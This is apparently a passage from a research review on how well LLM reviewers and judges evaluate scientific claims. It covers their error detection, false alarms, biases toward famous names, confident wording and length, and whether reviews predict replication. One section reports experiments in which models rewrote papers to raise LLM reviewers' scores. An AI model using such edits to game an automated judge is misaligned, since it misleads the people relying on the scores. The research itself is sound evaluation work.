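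Access to tools helped only when the system used them. Claude Code is an agent that can run programs and download papers, but with the short prompt it only read the paper and replied, so it caught 28.8% of the astrophysics errors. With the long instructions it wrote and ran 21 scripts and caught 61.0%, but it still downloaded no cited papers and caught only 26.7% of the citation errors. Skepthical, a system built by Zubeldia and colleagues that has to read the cited papers, caught 46.7% of them. This advantage disappeared on machine learning papers, probably because the models' training had already covered that literature. An automated reviewer may likewise do well on well-known circuits and much worse on new ones.

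Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested review systems on 24 papers from eight fields in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* and found a similar ceiling. Their best system, GPT-5.5 reading passage by passage with a running summary, caught 71.6% of planted errors. It caught 85.2% of errors in experimental design or analysis but only 47.3% of small changes to formulas and numbers.

Litvak (2026), *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71, and the weakest system, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. For one of these, Litvak deleted a paper's statements about pre-registration and about having reported every measure, and no system flagged that either was missing. The name-mover paper would have a similar gap if it left out the experiment that disabled all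 three heads, because the rest of the evidence would suggest that the task depends on them. A good reviewer would ask for that experiment, but would first have to think of it.

The planted errors differ too much between studies for the rise from 27% to over 70% to show progress. The models caught nearly every error in Litvak's first set, so Litvak made the errors harder. *FLAWS* (2025), another benchmark, instructed a model to discard any planted error that a language model would find more than about 20% of the time, so a low score on it is partly a result of this filtering.

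Planted errors that are invalid or undetectable can also lower a detection rate. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged only 33 to be clearly valid. To avoid this problem, Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, verified that each of 145 errors was detectable, with the contradicting evidence still in the paper. Two older open models caught 12.1% of these errors, and 22.2% after being instructed to cross-check the paper's claims, so undetectable errors do not explain the low rates.

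Comparisons between models and human reviewers are even less exact, because the *BMJ* reviewers' 30% and GPT-5.5's 71% come from different papers with different errors. Shah's experiment suggests that human reviewers can miss even blatant errors, but it doesn't provide a rate to compare with those of current models.

### False alarms

A detection rate means little without a *false-alarm rate*, which is how often the reviewer objects to something correct, because a reviewer that objected to every sentence would catch every planted error. If an automated reviewer rejects 71% of false explanations, its balanced accuracy is about 0.81 when it also rejects 10% of true ones, but about 0.56 when it rejects 60% of them, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

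Neither the human figures above nor Litvak's include a false-alarm rate. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers while catching its 71 errors, or about 51 per paper. Some of the comments that didn't match a planted error may be correct, since the original papers had flaws of their own, but nobody checked. In general, the systems that caught more errors also made more comments. Pooling several systems' comments raises the detection rate but also adds together their mistaken objections. Dycke and Gurevych's design is less vulnerable to false alarms, because a complaint that appears in the reviews of both the original and the damaged copy cancels out.

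Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by having the systems review clean copies of the same papers. For most of the capable systems, fewer than 10% of objections were clearly false. The exceptions were the three models given long instructions, which had rates of 11.5% to 22.7% on machine learning papers. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of objections about general issues.

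These rates are probably low because ambiguous objections did not count as false. Skepthical's rates, 2.8% and 4.0%, call for particular caution because its mathematics module decided which mathematical objections were correct, including its own.

The percentage of objections that are false may also not show how many papers are affected. On the 15 clean machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 with the long instructions raised 69 objections, of which nine (13%) were false, an average of 0.6 per paper. The harm to true explanations depends on how seriously people take a single objection and how many of the explanations under review are true.

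False alarms also bother users of these tools. Nguyen and colleagues put their system online, where users gave its comments 407 likes and 283 dislikes. A language model classified 38.5% of the disliked comments as false positives, 17.3% as trivial, and 22.3% as correct points that the author had dismissed. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so the votes cannot give an overall false-alarm rate.

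One remedy is to check each objection before reporting it. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of errors in published AI papers, GPT-5 first looks for objective mistakes, then reviews its findings in a second pass and removes those it considers false positives. This should help with careless objections, but less with misunderstandings that the model repeats. A stricter filter can also discard correct objections, as happened when ProReviewer noted faulty conclusions in its log but didn't include them in its reviews.

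## What sways a reviewer besides the evidence

Reviewers can miss evidence, and they can also be swayed by things that aren't evidence, such as a famous author or a confident tone. To measure this, researchers give reviewers two versions of a claim that have the same evidence and differ in only one such feature. A consistent difference between the verdicts is a bias, even when nobody knows whether the claim is true.

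### Famous names

In 2017, Tomkins and colleagues ran an experiment at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, in which only some reviewers could see authors' names. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* notes that the call for papers announced that the conference would use both methods. *The present and future of peer review* reports that reviewers who saw the names were significantly more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies.

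Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether an author's reputation sways reviewers, using an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, one of his former PhD students. As *Pandora's Box* recounts, they invited 3,300 researchers to review it, and each invitation named only Smith, only Inoua or nobody. Of those who saw Smith's name, 38.5% agreed to review it, compared with 28.5% of those who saw Inoua's and 30.7% of those who saw no name. People who accept because of a famous name may also be kinder reviewers, so the researchers compared marks only among people whose invitations had named nobody. Each was randomly given a version of the paper that named Smith, Inoua or nobody, and the version with Smith's name received the highest marks.

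Language models respond to similar labels. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), LLM judges chose between two answers while researchers varied each answer's stated source. The judges most favoured answers attributed to an expert, then those attributed to an unspecified human, a language model and an unknown source, in that order. They also favoured answers with a recent date. The judges almost never mentioned the labels in their written reasons, so reading those reasons is a poor way to check for this bias. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites further evidence that authors' affiliation, seniority and publication history bias LLM reviewers of whole papers. Hiding the names removes most of the problem for both people and models.

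### What the reviewer already believes

A paper's conclusion can sway reviewers, and it is hard to hide from them. In 1977, the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical views.

The evidence on language models is much thinner. *BiasScope* (2026), which automatically searches for biases in LLM judges, reports one case in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, compared two answers to a geometry problem. The model favoured the answer that applied a familiar theorem and overlooked a more accurate explanation in the other. One case from a small model proves little, but a preference for the familiar would be a serious flaw in a judge of mechanistic explanations. For example, the explanation that GPT-2 small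 tracks who gives the drink and who receives it is more familiar but much less faithful than the explanation that it detects a repeated name.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

In the human experiment most relevant to mechanistic explanations, Weisberg and colleagues (2008) described psychological findings to people and asked how satisfying they found an explanation of each. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the viewpoint of someone who knows less. The bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants read a version with an extra statement that brain scans trace the curse to circuitry in the frontal lobe, which adds nothing to either explanation.

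The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts. Experts found good explanations less satisfying with the irrelevant neuroscience than without it.

It is easy to write a bad mechanistic explanation, one that names real parts of a network but only restates that the network gets the answer right. For example, someone could say that GPT-2 small completes the drink sentence correctly because its later attention layers pick out the appropriate name.

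The effect has held up, though it is small. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) tested 385 students and found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of both good and bad explanations, while brain images added nothing beyond the text. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants that found a mild but highly significant effect among laypeople.

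Väth and colleagues ran an online study in which 430 people gave 1,624 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3. Adding neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. Good explanations averaged only 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, even though the bad ones explained nothing. Experts were less impressed by neuroscience, but no better than other participants at telling good explanations from bad. An earlier study they cite found a much wider gap among experts, 1.53 against −0.66. Ratings also varied between the 18 findings about as much as between good and bad explanations. In a classroom version that used only one finding, the curse of knowledge, 887 students preferred the good explanation without the neuroscience, so results from a few examples can mislead.

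The bad explanations in Weisberg's experiments were circular rather than false, and participants rated how satisfying they were. The experiments therefore show that irrelevant detail can make an empty explanation more satisfying, but not that it makes people believe a false one.

### Plausible explanations and LLM judges

Nobody appears to have run Weisberg's experiment on language models. In the nearest counterpart, *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong. The models saw each answer alone and with various explanations that supported it.

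| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary explanation for a wrong answer misled judges as much as a deliberately persuasive one. Even when judges had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" after seeing it alone, they accepted it 36–39% of the time when it came with a plausible explanation.

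Explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Cai and colleagues separated this from the ability to tell right from wrong with two measures from signal detection theory:

*d*′ = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*R*)

*c* = ½[*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*)]

*W* is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, *R* is the share of right answers that it rejects, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d*′ means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means a greater readiness to accept. With the average rates in the table, a plain explanation lowers *c* from −0.46 to −0.84 but hardly changes *d*′ (0.54 to 0.61). Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge and reached the same conclusion. Balanced accuracy alone would not show the change, because it only moves from 0.60 to 0.59.

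The judges did respond to the explanations' content. Generic text with no details about the question made them slightly more likely to reject an answer, and an explanation from a different question made them much more likely to reject it. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna did show the effect on a second dataset. GPT-5.4 fell from 35% to 27%.

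Text that merely looks like an explanation therefore doesn't seem to be enough for these judges. Weisberg asked a different question, whether adding irrelevant technical detail to an otherwise unchanged explanation improves its rating. An equivalent test for mechanistic explanations would add true but irrelevant facts about layers and heads to both good and circular accounts of a network.

### Confident wording

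Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested how writing style affects LLM reviewers. They took 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted, spread evenly over the conference's 21 subject areas, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each paper in several ways. One pair of versions differed in how confidently the paper stated its claims. Another differed in whether the English had features typical of native or non-native writers, though the rewriting introduced no grammatical errors. Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10. The researchers treated any score above 4.5 as an acceptance.

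Whether the English looked native made no significant difference for any of the six. Confidence affected all of them.

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Average scores | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 and 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 and 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
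| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 and 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 and 6.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 and 7.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 and 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

Some decisions would have changed even if the reviewers had read the same version twice. The standard deviation of Gemini's scores for the same paper was 1.24 points across runs, compared with about 0.5 for GPT-5.5 and Claude. The difference between the last two columns is therefore a better guide to the effect of wording. It is about 18 points for Claude, 12 for GLM, and 5 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

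These differences come more from penalties for caution than from rewards for confidence. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges (words such as "appears" and "may") per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models tested this way.

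A hedge arguably changes a paper's content. "Head 9.9 appears to copy the name" is a weaker claim than "head 9.9 copies the name", and a reviewer could reasonably value it less. The cautious versions also scored lowest of the four kinds of rewrite, 0.895 out of 1, on an automated check of factual consistency with the originals. But the evidence was the same in both versions, and where evidence is incomplete, the cautious statement is more accurate. A reviewer that penalises caution encourages researchers to claim more than their experiments support.

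Claude Sonnet 4.6 had by far the largest imbalance in decisions, and it changed its verdict on a fifth of papers when only the wording changed. It also agreed best with the human reviewers, scoring 0.882 on the study's measure of alignment, compared with 0.835 between humans. High agreement with human reviewers therefore doesn't show that a reviewer's verdicts are unaffected by wording.

Style may also sway human reviewers, but the evidence is weaker. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment with preliminary evidence that readers rate the same abstract lower when it is written in non-native-like English, and a 2024 simulation of peer review that found a modest association between writing style and recommendations to publish.

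### Generous scores

Some LLM reviewers score nearly everything highly, whatever its style. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, gave nine open-weight models the full text of papers from machine learning conferences and other venues. The models' average scores ranged from 7.56 to 8.98 out of 10, about 3 to 5 points above those of human reviewers. On papers that people had rated 3 or below, the models were off by roughly 4.5 to 6.2 points, compared with 0.55 to 1.02 on papers rated 7 or above. A program that gave every paper an 8 would produce much the same pattern, so the smaller errors on highly rated papers don't show that the models judge those papers better.

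Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, found that GPT-5-mini overrated papers with low human ratings even when they gave it a reference paper for every possible score and told it to look hard for weaknesses. The human reviewers had all agreed on each reference paper.

Newer models are not all so lenient. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores for ICLR 2026 of 7.3 from GPT reviewers, 6.1 from Claude reviewers and 4.3 from people. On Macharla Vasu and colleagues' sample from the same conference, GPT-5.5 gave an average score of about 3.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave about 4.5. The two studies used different papers and instructions, and instructions matter a great deal. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) tested five prompts on six models and found that the same model could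 be too lenient with one prompt and too strict with another, and that no prompt worked best for every model.

### Similar text, order and length

A preference for text like their own would be a particular problem in models that grade explanations written by other models. Bao and colleagues' judges rated AI-written hypotheses above those written by scientists, which could reflect such a preference. Baumann and colleagues found that when GPT models rewrote papers, GPT reviewers' scores tended to rise more than Claude's. Self-preference could explain this difference, but GPT reviewers may respond more to rewriting of any kind. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a Claude model to rewrite the papers as well.

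In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not score the confident versions written by Claude Opus 5 significantly above the human-written originals. This is evidence against a strong preference for text from a related model, but it is only partial because the rewriting left more than half of the sentences unchanged.

The effects of order and length were found earlier. Zheng and colleagues described biases of LLM judges in 2023, and later catalogues include favouring an answer for its position or greater length, as *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) recounts. A 2024 test of six cognitive biases found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites ten studies of order effects alone. Order matters only when a judge compares explanations side by side, and repeating the comparison in reverse order exposes the effect.

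Length is harder to deal with because a faithful explanation may need more words than a vague one. *BiasScope* found that Llama 3.1 8B preferred more detailed explanations even when the details added nothing. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2026 study of research papers in which length and complex language were more strongly associated with high ratings from ChatGPT than with high ratings from experts in many fields. Human participants in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* also found longer explanations more satisfying, and *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* adds that people like explanations with more causes, or with an uninformative label for the phenomenon.

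### Rewriting a paper to please the reviewer

If presentation affects scores, authors can revise a paper until its score rises. Hatzel and colleagues tested this on 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main conferences on language processing. About a third had been rejected. One model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed each paper and edited it in response, for ten rounds. The researchers varied how much the model could change, and as a baseline they had it review unedited papers again.

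| What the editor could do | Score rose | Score fell | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 28% | −0.03 |
| Make cosmetic edits only | 36% | 22% | 0.20 |
| Edit with no rule for or against deeper changes | 31% | 25% | 0.07 |
| Change anything, including the results | 36% | 28% | 0.10 |

The effect size *d* measures the average change in score relative to its variation, and 0.2 is small by convention. Cosmetic edits raised the scores of 36% of papers, but 27% of scores rose without any edits because the model's scores vary from one run to the next. The effect was larger among rejected papers, where cosmetic edits raised 42% of scores and lowered 19%. Only the cosmetic edits had a statistically significant effect on the full set of papers.

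The freedom to invent results helped less than cosmetic editing, but the model rarely used it. Nearly all its edits in that setting added material about methods, and Hatzel and colleagues suggest that its safety training discouraged fabrication or that the additions made the papers inconsistent. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how reviewers would respond to invented results. Most of the cosmetic edits clarified the text, but many reorganised it, which can change a paper considerably without adding much content.

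Because the reviewer and the editor were the same model, the gains may be specific to that model. Baumann and colleagues found some evidence that such gains carry over to other models. They had two GPT models rewrite 60 ICLR papers once, guided by an AI review, and had two GPT reviewers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score the results. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale, and all three reviewers raised more scores than they lowered.

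Hatzel and colleagues object that Baumann's instructions did not limit the rewriting to cosmetic changes and may have encouraged deeper ones. They found no significant effect when they used similar instructions without the parts that might encourage deeper changes (third row of the table). Baumann and colleagues checked the changes and found mostly stylistic edits, with more words of emphasis and more hedges. Since hedges lowered scores in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiments, something else in the rewriting must have outweighed their effect. Overall scores went up even though the more substantive edits made the papers worse, mostly by adding interpretations that the results did not support.

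Baumann and colleagues argue from this that current AI systems should not write reviews. Human reviewers have biases too, but these vary from person to person, so some cancel out when a conference combines several reviews. An author who learns to please one reviewer gains little with the next. Models trained on similar data probably share many errors, so rewriting a paper in one way can raise its scores from all of them.

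A paper may deserve a higher score if the edits make it clearer. Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can improve readability, but they point out that these edits add no experiments, that no human checks them, and that they serve the reviewer's preferences. Neither study had people review both versions, so we don't know how much of the gain was deserved.

The reply is reasonable for conference scores, which are partly about presentation. It is much weaker for judging whether a mechanistic explanation is faithful, because the quality of the writing doesn't change what GPT-2 small computes. Better writing could still help a reviewer by making the evidence easier to check, but then it should raise the scores of true explanations and lower those of false ones. Researchers could test this by rewriting equal numbers of true and false explanations. If scores rose equally for both, the rewriting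 would only have made the reviewer more lenient, as the explanations did in Cai and colleagues' experiment.

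## Whether a good review predicts that a finding holds up

A reviewer can ignore names, tone and length and still be wrong about which findings are true. Planted errors test this only for the kinds of mistakes somebody thought to plant. With real claims, researchers have to wait to see which ones hold up, then check whether the reviews predicted this. That check measures the reviews' *predictive validity*, which is how well a measurement predicts the later outcome it is meant to predict.

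Researchers have used two such outcomes, which people often confuse. These are influence, usually measured by citations, and confirmation, above all *replication*, in which someone tests the same claim on new data and gets a similar result. A paper on head 9.9 could collect thousands of citations and still describe the head wrongly, so only confirmation resembles faithfulness, and only partly. GPT-2 small has not changed since 2019, so anyone who reruns Wang and colleagues' experiments on the same sentences should get the same numbers, but still won't know whether "name mover" is too narrow a description.

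### Scores and citations

Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citation counts for the 414 papers it had accepted. A few papers receive most of the citations, so they used the logarithm of the count. Its correlation with the reviewers' average quality score was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared elsewhere. Among the traced papers, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones.

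*Restriction of range* may explain at least part of the difference. A correlation shrinks when the items under study vary little on one of the two measures. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) suggests this as the likely reason for the near-zero figure, since accepted papers nearly all have good scores. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, give an example from the selection of pilots. Scores on a screening test correlated at 0.64 with success in pilot training, but at only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores, because those applicants' scores differed so little.

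For normally distributed scores, the size of the effect is easy to work out:

*r*′ = *rk* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²)

Here *r* is the correlation across all the items, *r*′ is the correlation within the selected group, and *k* is the standard deviation of scores in that group divided by the standard deviation overall. If a conference accepts the top quarter of papers by score, *k* is about 0.49 for the accepted papers and 0.73 for the rejected ones. If scores and citations correlated at 0.30 across all submissions to NeurIPS 2014, the formula gives 0.22 for the rejected papers, which matches the observed value, and 0.15 for the accepted ones. On these assumptions, restriction of range explains a little under half of the gap between the two groups, and the rest is small enough to be due to chance.

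Among the accepted papers, two other scores predicted citations better than the quality score did. Reviewers' judgments of whether a paper was likely to have a major impact correlated with citations at 0.16, and their confidence in their own reviews correlated at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, and that clear writing also attracts citations. If so, some of what predicts citations has little to do with whether a paper is right.

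There is a similar dispute about grant review, with far more data. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks applications by percentile score and mostly funds them in order, best first. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* summarises an analysis of about 130,000 funded grants. On average, grants that scored one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations to their papers, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents.

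In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better. They report an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.54, which means that a random grant from the more-cited half had a better score than a random grant from the less-cited half about 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. Scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. Grants with scores of 2 or better received more citations than the rest, but between 3 and 20 the scores barely predicted citations.

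Cutting the sample at the 20th percentile narrows the range, so a weaker relationship was to be expected. But Fang, Bowen and Casadevall have a good reason for the cut. The NIH seldom funds applications beyond that point, so it has to make its hard choices within that group. Both results can be right, because reviewers may be able to separate strong applications from weak ones across the whole pool but be close to useless for choosing among the strong ones.

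Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH, think such studies cannot settle the question. The NIH negotiates changes with applicants before it pays, so the funded project differs from the one reviewers scored. Lindner and Nakamura also object to using citations as a measure. Researchers cite papers that help them persuade readers, and they cite strong positive results more than equally relevant weak ones. Even studies with more than 1,000 citations often fail to hold up.

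Language models have matched people at predicting citations, although neither does it well. Akella and colleagues found that scores from one open model, gpt-oss-120b, had a correlation of 0.21 with citations after five years, compared with 0.14 for human scores. Papers that old may have been discussed in the model's training data, so its scores may partly reflect which papers had already become famous. The model also tended to give lower scores to disruptive work, which departs from earlier research instead of building on it. The correlation was −0.21 for the model and −0.09 for people. A reviewer with this tendency might undervalue an explanation that contradicts the accepted one.

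### How well people forecast replications

The largest test so far of whether later studies confirm published findings is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. By the usual criterion, a statistically significant result in the same direction, 151 claims (55%) replicated. Counted by paper, the figure was 49%. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that the effects were on average less than half as large as in the original studies.

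These papers had all been published in journals, so a paper that passed peer review had about a one in two chance of replicating. We can't tell from this whether peer review predicts replication, because nobody tried to replicate the papers that journals rejected.

The base rate matters for judging any forecaster. If 55% of claims replicate, someone who always predicts success is right 55% of the time. The base rate depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 criteria, and the share of successes ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

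*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compares human forecasts that two teams collected for 3,000 papers as part of SCORE. One team, Replication Markets, ran surveys that rewarded accuracy, as well as prediction markets in which participants traded assets whose value depended on whether a claim replicated. The researchers read the market price as the probability that the claim would replicate. The other team, repliCATS, had groups discuss each claim in a structured way and then combined their estimates mathematically.

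The markets and the discussion groups both had a median AUC of 0.76 on 37 papers with high-powered replications. The markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly and the groups 68%. If the 37 papers replicated at a typical rate, both methods did clearly better than always predicting success. But with only 37 outcomes, the 95% margin of error on a 68% hit rate is about 15 points either way, so we can't tell which method is better or rule out that the groups were only slightly better than chance.

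Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view about classic psychology findings in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*. The markets predicted replication outcomes to some extent, but running the replications was much more informative.

People can predict some replication results without expertise. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology predicted whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% of the time when they were also told how strong the original evidence was. So plausibility is some evidence of truth in social science, but everyone has a lifetime's experience of that subject matter and nobody has comparable experience of attention heads.

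### Automated forecasts of replications

SCORE also funded three automated systems, which their teams designed to predict human experts' assessments. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems' scores corresponded modestly to human judgements but did not distinguish the claims that replicated from those that did not. The human forecasts were informative about replication, so the systems apparently picked up parts of human judgement that had little to do with the outcome. An LLM judge trained on experts' ratings of mechanistic explanations could fail in the same way.

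The Center for Open Science then held a public contest, described in its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) and two later reports. Teams received the text of each claim, information about the article and key statistics such as the effect size. They could use language models or another automated method to estimate the probability *p* that the claim would replicate. The organisers graded the estimates with the *Brier score*, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. The outcomes in the first round were unpublished, so no system could have read them.

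| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat a constant 0.5 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replication rate, top fifth of predictions minus bottom fifth | 4 points | about 45 points | 32 points |

In the first round, every team would have done better by ignoring the claims and answering 0.5 each time. The organisers released the first round's outcomes for training before the second round, and this time every team did better than a constant 0.5. Seven of the 15 teams were new, so the extra data may not fully explain the improvement. But the new claims came from the same programme as the old ones, which made it easier to learn from past results.

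The third round drew its claims from a different project, on health behaviour. The systems still ranked claims nearly as well as before, but their probabilities were less accurate, especially the most confident ones. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams had come to expect the higher replication rate of the earlier rounds, and it cautions that 41 claims are too few for strong conclusions. The table also uses each team's best set of predictions, picked after the outcomes were known, which makes the results look better in all three rounds. The organisers' target for a useful system is a Brier score consistently below 0.20.

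### Predicting experiments that nobody has run

Language models have done better at forecasting the results of new machine learning experiments. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose changes to programs for eight standard tasks, such as classifying toxic comments. Each model implemented its own changes and measured the new scores. Five models then predicted those scores from the task, the existing code, the idea and the code edits. The experiments were new, so their results could not have been in the models' training data.

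Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting the direction of the change for 82% of 269 ideas. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the real changes (*R*² = 0.49). GPT-6 Astra got the direction right for 76% of ideas (*R*² = 0.38), and Kimi K3, the weakest model, for 69% (*R*² = 0.13). All five models underestimated large changes. The three strongest did worse when they saw only the idea and not the code edits, though the differences were mostly within the margin of error. None of the models that proposed ideas was noticeably more optimistic about its own ideas, unlike the LLM judges that rated AI-written hypotheses above scientists'.

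The correlation of 0.7 is not fairly comparable with the much lower ones for peer review. Half of the time, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would worsen the score, so that the outcomes would vary widely, and a wider range raises a correlation. Forecasts would probably be less informative for an agent choosing among ideas that were all meant to help. Performance also varied greatly by task, with GPT-6 Astra's *R*² at 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another. The study had no human forecasters, so it cannot show whether an experienced engineer would have done better.

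Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, did recruit experts. Their forecasters had to say which of two research ideas would win on most of a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 was right on 51.9% of 1,585 pairs, even with a tool for finding earlier papers. After training on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs, it was right on 77%. (The 51.9% is a little better than it looks. An answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places, so independent coin flips would have scored 25%.)

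On a harder set of 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system was right on 64.4%, while the majority vote of five experts was right on 48.9%, no better than guessing. The difference is seven pairs, so its size is uncertain. Even a panel of the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were in, reached 60%.

To exclude leaked answers, Wen and colleagues used only pairs in which at least one idea appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and they limited the search tool to papers from before that date. They also tested the system on 35 ideas from unpublished projects, and it was right 63.6% of the time.

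Such precautions matter because a model that has read a result can recall it and appear to forecast it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) found that measured accuracy rose steadily with the amount of leaked data. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) excluded papers whose results had already appeared in talks, abstracts or news stories, and asked the models to report any results they recalled. The models recalled no results from the 39 remaining papers, but did recall some from the excluded ones. Their forecasts for the 39 papers were generally very accurate, which is encouraging, although a model may not always report, or be able to tell, that it is remembering a result.

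Predictions are much less accurate in the natural sciences. In *SciPredict* (2026), human experts predicted the outcomes of experiments with about 20% accuracy, and some models did slightly better. But the experts could tell which questions they were likely to get right. They were right on 80% of those they considered most predictable and 5% of those they considered least predictable. The models could not make this distinction. Akella and colleagues similarly found that LLM reviewers reported high confidence in their scores regardless of how far these were from the human ones. In practice, identifying which predictions are guesses may matter more than a few points of accuracy, because those cases can be tested by experiment.

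### What carries over to mechanistic explanations

Forecasting has worked best where there were many past results from similar cases. Training on earlier outcomes greatly improved the forecasts of Wen and colleagues, and probably those of the teams in the replication contest. Bansal and colleagues' models had no such training, but their tasks were old public competitions of a kind people have discussed online for years.

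None of these studies used a record of mechanistic claims that later work confirmed or overturned, and it is unclear whether a large enough record exists. Wen and colleagues filtered out papers about "understanding", which would presumably remove most interpretability research. So evidence that a model can predict which training method will score higher does not show that it can predict whether head 9.9 still copies names on a new set of sentences.

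Anyone building a record would have to decide what counts as confirmation, which is harder for mechanistic explanations than in psychology. García-Carrasco and colleagues found that head 9.9 also moves letters, which suggests that the claim that it moves names is too narrow but does not overturn it. Marking the original explanation simply as "confirmed" or "overturned" would mislead a forecaster. Success rates in social science can range from 29% to 75% depending on the criterion, and the range for mechanistic explanations could easily be as wide.

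Published work would also be a lopsided sample. Lindner and Nakamura point out that scientists rarely repeat one another's studies or publish results that contradict their own hypotheses. Well-known circuits would be poor test cases because current models may have memorised the findings about them.

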